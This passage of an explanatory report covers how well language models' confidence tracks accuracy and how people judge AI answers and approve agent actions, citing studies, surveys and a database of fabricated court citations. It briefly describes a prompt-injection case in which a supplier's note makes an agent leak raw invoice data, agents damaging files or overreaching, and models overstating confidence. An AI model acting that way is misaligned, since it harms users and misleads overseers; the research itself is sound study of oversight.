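Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. If answers given with 95% confidence are right 75% of the time, software can display 75% instead. Doing this in every confidence band would remove the whole 0.0185 penalty for poor calibration. But the credit for discrimination would still be only 0.0014, so the scores would be accurate but almost useless for finding the wrong answers. The fix may also fail on new material, as Moon's did on a second set of trivia questions.

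Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect discrimination gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. The 100 invented answers have an AUROC of 0.55.

Expected calibration error depends on how testers group the answers. If they put all 100 in a single band, the error falls from 11 points to 9, because underconfidence at 60% cancels out some of the overconfidence at higher confidence levels. Bands with few answers are also noisy. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers with 80% confidence, the share it gets right will typically differ from 80% by several points by chance alone.

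### Token probabilities

A model computes a probability for every token it generates, so the confidence signal that takes the least extra computation is the probability of its answer. This works best on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4's expected calibration error on such questions rose from 0.7 points after pretraining to 7.4 after reinforcement learning. This result covers one model from 2023 and one kind of question, so it does not prove that fine-tuning ruins calibration in general, though people still cite it as proof.

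Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because the same answer can take many forms. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives a probability of 40% to "Paris", 35% to "It's Paris", 20% to "The capital is Paris" and 5% to "Lyon". Its total confidence in Paris is 95%, but no single wording has a probability above 40%. Long answers tend to have even lower probabilities, since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

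The probability a model assigns to its answer is also harder to interpret in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Once the working reaches a conclusion, the model is very likely to repeat it, even if the working was unsound. The probability of the final answer then mostly reflects how consistent the answer is with the working.

Token probabilities can still be informative in fine-tuned models, as the experiments with Gemma 3 27B showed. But ordinary chatbot users never see them, and some companies don't supply them to developers either.

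### Stated confidence

Anyone can ask a model how sure it is. Words such as "probably" have no fixed meaning, so testers usually ask for a number. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that the numbers stated by chat models of the time were often better calibrated than the models' token probabilities.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, describes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The models in its original tests were poorly calibrated. They stated high confidence in their answers, most of which were wrong.

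Those models are now old. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was getting 59.1% of the exam right, according to Artificial Analysis. On a fixed test, calibration error may fall only because accuracy rises, even if a model's confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that states 90% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of 82 points when it gets 8% of the questions right and 31 points when it gets 59% right. AUROC is a useful check because it is always 0.5 when confidence is constant.

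Newer research suggests that training and reasoning can make stated confidence more informative. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length, on six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. The researchers attribute this to habits such as considering alternatives and backtracking, because calibration got worse when they removed these steps from the models' reasoning.

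How developers reward the reasoning also affects calibration. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained a small model in two ways. The usual method rewarded only right answers, so the model gained nothing by stating its confidence honestly. The alternative also had the model state its confidence and reduced its reward according to the Brier score. On questions that required combining several facts, the expected calibration error was 37 points with the usual method and 3 with the alternative, while accuracy was almost the same. This is good evidence that training choices contribute to overconfidence, though it doesn't show how any commercial developer trains its models.

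Stated confidence can still be unreliable where people most want to rely on it, as it was at the top of the scale in the prediction-market tests. High confidence is therefore only a weak reason to skip checking an answer, although low confidence is a good reason to check one.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times. If the model has learned a fact, it should keep giving the same answer, but guesses tend to vary, as DeepSeek-V3's did when it was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday.

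Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a measure of this variation in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. They sampled several answers to each question and used a language model to sort them by meaning. Two answers went into the same group if each implied the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. If p is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is

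H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose a model gives ten answers, of which seven mean one thing, two another and one a third. Then H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80. H is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning. The answers have to be sorted by meaning because a measure based on wording would give 2.30 for ten differently worded answers even if every one meant "Paris".

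Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. An AUROC of 0.79 means that in about one in five comparisons between a right and a wrong answer, the wrong one looked more certain. The models were small by today's standards, so the ranking of the methods is more likely than the exact scores to hold for current models.

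*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the OpenAI paper that introduced SimpleQA, tested how well a model's stated confidence and its tendency to repeat an answer predict accuracy. OpenAI's models consistently overstated their confidence. To measure repetition, the researchers asked each question 100 times and recorded how often the most common answer came up. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, that frequency roughly matched the answer's accuracy.

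Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They also grouped sampled answers by meaning and used the share in the largest group as the confidence. Base models were well calibrated by this measure, but reinforcement learning tended to make models overconfident, and reasoning before answering also worsened calibration. The o1-preview result suggests that these problems are avoidable, but a developer can't assume that nine matching answers out of ten mean a 90% chance of being right.

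The evidence from direct comparisons suggests that agreement among a model's answers is a better way to find errors than its stated confidence. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, although even two can help, as they did in the consistency check in Kalai and colleagues' case study once errors were penalised. Checking for agreement also misses any error that the model repeats. If the training data contain a popular misconception, the model may give it every time, with a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish such errors from the arbitrary ones that their method is meant to detect.

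### Easy questions and consistency

In *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google tested how consistently 18 models answer 544 questions that people find easy. They built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

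The drop of about 11 points means that many errors occurred on only some tries when the researchers repeated or slightly changed a question. If each model had failed on the same questions every time, the stricter requirement would have made no difference. For comparison, a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get five in a row right 86% of the time.

The single-try figure is the relevant one for someone who asks a question once, but the stricter figure matters more to a company that will send a model thousands of similar requests and needs it to handle all of them. The stricter figure is also a reason to be cautious about informal testing, since a person who tries a question once and gets a good answer has learned little about how the model will answer when a colleague words it differently.

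Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text questions. People who use models only for text can expect fewer failures of this kind. The questions also came from known failures, so the results show where models are still weak but don't measure how often they get easy questions wrong in general.

### Questions that the benchmarks don't cover

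A benchmark's error rate applies to its own mix of questions. Suppose a model is right on 99% of questions about well-known facts and 76% of questions about obscure ones. Someone who asks nine well-known questions for every obscure one would get right answers about 97% of the time, while a specialist who asks only obscure questions would get them 76% of the time. AA-Omniscience deliberately leaves out easy questions, so its scores probably understate how often ordinary users get right answers.

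The best model can also depend on the subject. In Artificial Analysis' first results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. These models are now out of date, but the accompanying advice to choose a model by its intended use rather than its overall rank still makes sense. An organisation can test models on its own questions, though a small test gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a model gets 76 out of 100 answers right, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

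When a model can search the web, a test measures how well it finds a good page and reads it correctly, rather than how well it recalls facts. Recall still helps, because a model needs some knowledge to know what to search for. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP, which in software usually stands for Model Context Protocol. A model that doesn't know this might search for "Multi Client Persistence". But a test without search doesn't measure how often a chatbot with search is wrong, and a confidence score measured without search may not be calibrated after the model reads an incorrect web page.

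Long answers are the hardest to score. A single confidence number for a two-page report doesn't show which sentence to check. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies into separate claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and the researchers sampled new answers to those questions and checked whether they agreed with the claim. This locates doubtful claims, but it takes many extra calls to the model for each paragraph.

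Some newer tests grade the whole document instead. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a set of 120 legal tasks that Artificial Analysis runs, checks each document against its source documents and gives no credit if it contains a material fabrication, even if it meets every other requirement. That is closer to how a court would treat a brief with an invented precedent, but a score of zero doesn't show how many false claims the document contained.

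## Experiments on how people judge answers and approve actions

Most chatbot users see only a model's answer, not its confidence signal, so they have to guess from the wording how likely the answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information readers lose this way.

### How well readers spot wrong answers

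The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each 40 questions that a model had already answered. Some groups got multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others got trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. Participants read the model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, taken from token probabilities.

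The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people did after reading the models' ordinary explanations. Its AUROC was 0.75 for the two older models and 0.78 for the GPT-4o version, while people scored 0.59 or 0.60, not much better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The experiment probably exaggerates this, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. But the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling which answers were wrong. Readers' self-rated knowledge of the subject made no clear difference.

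In a second experiment, the explanations began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths: a bare statement of about nine words, a short explanation, and a long one, typically of 64 to 115 words. Readers gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident, and with each increase in length. The extra text did not help them judge the answers. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

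The obvious remedy is to make the wording match the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the existing ratings where the two matched, for example where "I am not sure" introduced an answer in which the model had little confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves, but matched wording did not make those choices more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they rejected it, their own choice was right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. People using a model at home could look up the answer, so a well-placed "I am not sure" may be more useful to them than it was to the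 participants.

People can respond differently to the same wording in different languages. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they saw only the opening words of the model's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. They relied on strongly confident openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Models hedge more in Japanese, as Japanese speakers do, but this did little to prevent overreliance because participants also gave hedges less weight in Japanese than in English.

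Rathi and colleagues estimated how often people would rely on a confidently worded wrong answer by multiplying these rates by the share of confidently worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, the result was about 12% in Japanese and 7% in English. These figures are projections, because participants never saw a complete answer and the error rates came from a different set of questions. The calculation also assumes that people are as likely to rely on a confident answer when it is wrong as when it is right.

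### Sources, explanations and clarifying questions

Adding sources was the only change to answers that researchers tried in these experiments that clearly improved people's decisions. The evidence comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers preregistered their experiment, meaning that they published their plan before collecting data. They asked 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each and showed them replies from an invented assistant called Theta. Half of the replies were wrong. Replies came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to real web pages, both, or neither. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to search for themselves.

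| Reply contained | Agreed with Theta when it was right | Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(Agreement was often higher for wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.)

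Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources on their own raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. But the sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong, with average confidence rising from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

The last column of the table depends on Theta being wrong half the time. If people agreed at the same rates with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 72% of questions right with explanations and 69% with sources alone, and they would do best with both. Sources alone do better than explanations only when the assistant's accuracy is below about 75%. A developer choosing between the two would need to know how often the assistant is wrong on the questions people actually ask.

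Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, even people who opened a link answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not open any. The links may not explain all of this difference, because people who open links may be more careful anyway. The researchers had also checked that the linked pages existed and were relevant, so the links were better than many that chatbots supply.

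Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the self-contradictory explanations 70% of the time and with the other wrong explanations 83% of the time. This difference is weak evidence that contradictions make readers more skeptical, because it rests on only three accidental examples. The 70% agreement is better evidence of how little some people check, since noticing the contradictions took no outside knowledge.

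Assistants can also make people less careful by asking questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences before recommending an option. Two of every three recommendations broke one of the stated requirements, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

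People who had answered the assistant's questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for those who had not. They accepted more of the flawed recommendations unchanged (52% against 39%) and more of the sound ones (76% against 61%), so the questions made people more likely to accept recommendations without making them better at telling sound ones from flawed ones. People were more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. The questions had no effect on how much people said they trusted the assistant, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the change in behaviour.

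### Confidence labels

The largest of these experiments measured only opinions. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues, several of whom did the work at Meta, showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with either no indicator or one of five kinds, including a verbal confidence label, a percentage and a row of source icons.

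The indicators made very little difference to perceived accuracy. On a five-point scale, answers presented with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those with low confidence 3.62. The researchers set the confidence level independently of whether the answer was right, so the experiment could show whether people respond to the indicators but not whether accurate ones would help them. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, an equally small gap, even though one of the wrong answers advised watering a snake plant every day.

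Verbal labels led to slightly more trust than percentages, by 0.13 standard deviations, but the differences between indicators disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. That doesn't weaken the result much, because someone who already knows whether an answer is right has no use for a confidence label. The bigger limitation is that participants didn't have to act on what they read.

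Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what a confidence figure means. Some took 85% as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Even a well-calibrated label could lead that person to rely too much on the system.

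### Approving dangerous commands

If a user carelessly approves an agent's request, the agent can delete files or leak data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on such approvals. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automatic reviewer would replace most approval prompts in Claude Code, its programming agent, by default for many customers. It published the experiment to support the change.

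Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

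Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. But Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start, which would explain part of the drop.

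Adding human approval to the automatic review would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because people refused just six commands that the reviewer would have let through. Someone who saw a prompt only occasionally might be more alert than these testers. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post about the announcement, Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands.

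Anthropic also reports that, in real use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which it sees as a sign that many are clicking by reflex. The figure alone is weak evidence of this, because most commands are harmless and even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them.

Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, so they do not approve everything automatically. But people can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, and a plan is easier to understand than a shell command. Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

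*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent acted on automatic approval instead of prompting the user.

### How far to trust the 13.6% figure

With more than a thousand testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points. The set-up raises more serious doubts. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, on code that wasn't theirs, and had nothing to lose if a command wiped it. A developer with a real database at stake might be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

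Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product and was about to make the reviewer the default. The article gives no figure for how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions. Comparing the reviewer with people requires that figure, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, but its absence doesn't affect the low human score.

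The company found a similar pattern in data from real projects. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. But the sessions were not a random sample, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode.

An independent experiment found no such advantage for automatic review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these were overreach, going beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third wrote rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action, such as spending money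 or deleting something.

The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that judged each action and 14.5 points less than the group with automatic review, so judging each action blocked about 6 points more than automatic review did. Yan's actions were milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands, and some users may have been happy with a few of them. Still, the result suggests that the large gap in Anthropic's experiment depends on the particular commands, people and reviewer, and isn't a general measure of human oversight.

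### What the prompt shows

Users may approve some actions carelessly because the prompt leaves out what they need to know. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

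*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts lead to better decisions. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains, because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

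The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
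| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People approved fewer unsafe actions when prompts gave more information, but they also refused slightly more safe requests. It is uncertain whether the summary worked better than the plain log, because the adjusted estimate was a 7.9-point reduction in unsafe approvals, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. People also took about twice as long to judge the more detailed prompts. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, so detailed prompts are practical only if an agent rarely asks for approval.

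Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the barest prompt, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. One possible reason is that half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command per session. If people check more carefully when bad requests are common, experiments with many of them will overstate how vigilant users are in daily work. The tasks and participants also differed, so this comparison can't establish that the share of unsafe requests explains the gap.

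### Whether overreliance and habitual approval share a cause

Both problems may have the same simple explanation. Checking takes effort, and most answers and actions turn out to be fine, so people learn to skip the check and judge by whatever is easy to see. This would explain the unopened links in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the persuasive power of long explanations and the falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers.

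But people also make mistakes because they lack knowledge or information, and more effort alone would not fix that. Steyvers and colleagues' participants did not know enough to answer many of the questions, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers made better decisions when the prompt told them more.

The number of prompts also doesn't easily explain Yan's results. Writing rules in advance cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, yet more overreach got through. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. Perhaps the rules they had written made them feel protected, much as answering an assistant's questions seems to have reassured people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Yan did not test this explanation. Also, 18 actions may be too few to cause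 fatigue.

If a general habit of skipping checks were the main cause, people who check answers carefully should also be careful when approving actions. The closest evidence is a survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, but the survey relied on self-reports and its sample was too small to rule out a moderate link. However, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were more careful about approving four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands.

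None of these experiments tested the same people on both judging answers and approving actions. The experiments on answers were short, with at most 60 questions per person, and were not designed to measure whether readers check less as they go on. It is therefore not known whether using a reliable chatbot all day makes readers less attentive, as 50 prompts appeared to do to the testers.

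## Surveys and public records: how often errors go unchecked

Experiments on overreliance last minutes or hours and use tasks that researchers choose. Researchers study how people treat AI output in ordinary work by surveying them or by searching public records for errors they missed. Neither method can measure the share of wrong answers that people accept without checking, because nobody knows how many wrong answers people receive.

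### What workers say they do

In *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG report that 66% of employees have relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. The researchers surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, who ran the survey, report that more than 32,000 of the respondents were workers.

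The survey question began "At your work, how often have you…" and listed behaviours including "Relied on AI output without evaluating the information". To that item, 34% answered "never", 24% "rarely" and 42% "sometimes" or more often. The 66% includes everyone who had ever done it, including those who did so only rarely. A worker who checks every figure but forwarded one meeting summary without reading it is counted the same as one who never checks anything. The 42% is a better guide to how many people do it regularly.

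Ryser and colleagues quote the result as 66% of employees relying on language models without verifying accuracy, which is too strong for a second reason: the question covered AI tools of every kind. Of the employees who use AI at work, 73% use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, but 45% use voice assistants such as Siri. The report also presents its results as the behaviour of employees who use AI, and 27% of all employees never intentionally use it at work, so 66% of users is about 48% of the whole workforce.

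More than half of respondents (56%) said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, 25% rarely and 31% sometimes or more often. The true figure could be higher, because people can report only the mistakes they noticed, and those who check least will notice the fewest. Although the survey was anonymous, the researchers suspect that some respondents under-reported careless use because it is embarrassing to admit.

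The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed employees in 17 countries in both 2022 and 2024. The share using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while their average trust rating fell from 4.5 to 4.3. The report describes the drop in trust as a healthy adjustment by people who had encountered AI fabrications. That is plausible, but the survey did not test it. Respondents may also have had different products in mind in 2024, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022.

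### What developers mean by trust

Software developers use AI tools more heavily than most people. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries for its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). Fewer than half of the respondents (14,304) answered the question about how much they trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work.

| Answer | Share |
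|---|---|
| Trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express any trust and reports that 87% of developers trust AI output to some degree, up from 31% in 2025. The two figures are not comparable because the answer options changed. In 2025, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. The most common complaint, from 66%, was about solutions that were almost right. Someone who distrusted the tools for that reason could choose "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without having changed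 their mind. On a more general question about attitudes, the share of developers with a favourable view of AI tools rose only slightly, from 60% in 2025 to 62% in 2026.

The new options are still more informative than the old scale because they show that most developers trust AI output only under certain conditions. Only 6.6% would rely on it for important decisions. The most popular condition is that the output is easy to verify, which programmers can do more often than most people because they can run the code and see whether it works.

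People who can check an AI answer do not always do so. In the same survey, 93% of respondents said it was at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite sources. But according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), only 16% were visiting the site more often to check where an AI answer came from. The others may have checked elsewhere, but most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment did not open the links they were shown either. Stack Overflow has an interest in the demand for sources, because it licenses its archive to AI developers and advertises the archive as a way to increase trust.

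These percentages don't represent developers in general. Our World in Data, which republishes the results, warns that the respondents are not a random sample, because frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see the survey invitation.

### After people meet a fabrication

Ryser and colleagues asked people how encountering fabrications had changed their trust and habits. They collected 192 responses to an online questionnaire in December 2024 and January 2025, mostly from Germany and Switzerland, and 187 respondents used language models. Most of the questions were open-ended.

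Sixty-eight percent of the users said they had encountered fabrications. When asked how this had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight fall and 31% a large one. The 31% figure probably overstates how much trust users lose in everyday use, because the questionnaire showed respondents an example of a fabrication and some lost trust when they saw it. One wrote that the example made them doubt every answer AI had ever given them.

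More people described changing how they used a model than giving up on it. A quarter said they decided whether to check an answer by how much an error would matter, for example checking material for a university essay but not trivia. One respondent reported trusting ChatGPT completely when a mistake would be harmless and 70% to 80% when the information had to be correct. Higher stakes justify more checking, although they don't make the answers any less accurate.

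Other respondents checked an answer only when it seemed strange. This is a poor way to catch fabrications, which are plausible by definition. Of the respondents who had noticed fabrications, 58% said they recognized them by their poor quality. Well-written fabrications are harder to notice, so respondents probably encountered fabrications more often than they reported.

In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% of respondents said they always verified what a model told them, 51% said they sometimes did and 11% said they never did. They cite a 2025 survey by the consulting firm EY in which only 27% of users in Germany said they checked AI output. The sample explains some of the gap, because Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email. Some of the 38% also overstated how careful they were, since several wrote elsewhere in the questionnaire that they accepted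 the model's summaries uncritically. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and only records of behaviour, such as chat logs, could show which is closer to the truth.

### A count of errors in court

Courts are one of the few places where people routinely check each other's documents and publish what they find. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches at HEC Paris, lists decisions worldwide that deal with fabricated material, usually citations of nonexistent cases.

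Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reported over 1,200 by early April 2026, and The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported 1,600 in June. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 cases on the database's page in October.

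A decision qualifies if the court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on fabricated material, and if it discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark. An opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed, and describes these exceptions as judgment calls. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, for instance, the court warned a man representing himself without establishing whether his filing contained fabrications. Charlotin's citation-checking software then found at least two fabrications.

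The list is cumulative, so although the total roughly tripled in under ten months, lawyers and litigants didn't necessarily become three times as careless. The list gained about five cases a day between the December and October counts, and Charlotin was already adding five or six a day in December. The rate therefore looks fairly steady in 2026, although Charlotin said in April that it was still rising.

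The pace of new cases also depends on how hard people look for them. Opposing lawyers find many of the fabrications, and they have more reason to search now that courts have begun to make offenders pay for the time it takes. In an Illinois case, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found their fake citations. Charlotin relies partly on readers to send in cases, and told Bloomberg Government that keeping up was starting to feel like too much. If Charlotin stopped, the count would level off regardless of how many fabrications reached court.

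The database also cannot show what fraction of AI-assisted filings contain errors, or whether that fraction is rising, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI, how many of those contain fabrications, or how many fabrications pass unnoticed. It does provide firm evidence that at least two thousand or so filings reached a court with errors that their authors should have caught.

### Who submits the errors

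Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October 2026 and counted the 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Expert witnesses, prosecutors, judges and others accounted for the rest.

The split between lawyers and people without one has hardly changed in a year. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn found 160 American cases involving people without a lawyer and 114 involving lawyers, using data from October 2025. Laypeople's errors are easier to understand, because they may have no training in finding cases and no money for a legal database. Lawyers have a professional duty to read what they cite, yet cases involving them have also risen quickly. Vaquill counts 14 American entries involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in just over nine months of 2026.

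Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, also looked up the firms. Half of them were lawyers working alone and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Small practices make up much of the American legal profession, so they would dominate the list even if every lawyer were equally careless. The figures therefore don't show that big firms check better, though they do have more staff to do it. The National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* describes how even a lawyer at one of the largest firms in the United States filed motions full of invented quotations. After the court pointed out the problems, she asked it to reconsider in a motion with even more fabrications. Her firm paid over $55,000 in the other side's legal fees.

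People whose job includes catching others' errors have also made them. In March 2026, a federal prosecutor with thirty years' experience resigned after filing a brief with fabricated quotations. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* names two federal judges, Henry Wingate of Mississippi and Julien Neals of New Jersey, who issued rulings with unchecked AI errors. An invented precedent could do more harm in a ruling than in a brief, because lawyers can cite rulings.

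Most entries do not name the tool, and among the 587 that involve American lawyers, only 117 do. ChatGPT is named most often, but 30 to 40 entries name products sold specifically to lawyers. The counts can't show which tool is safest, because they leave out how many lawyers use each one without trouble.

### What the courts do about it

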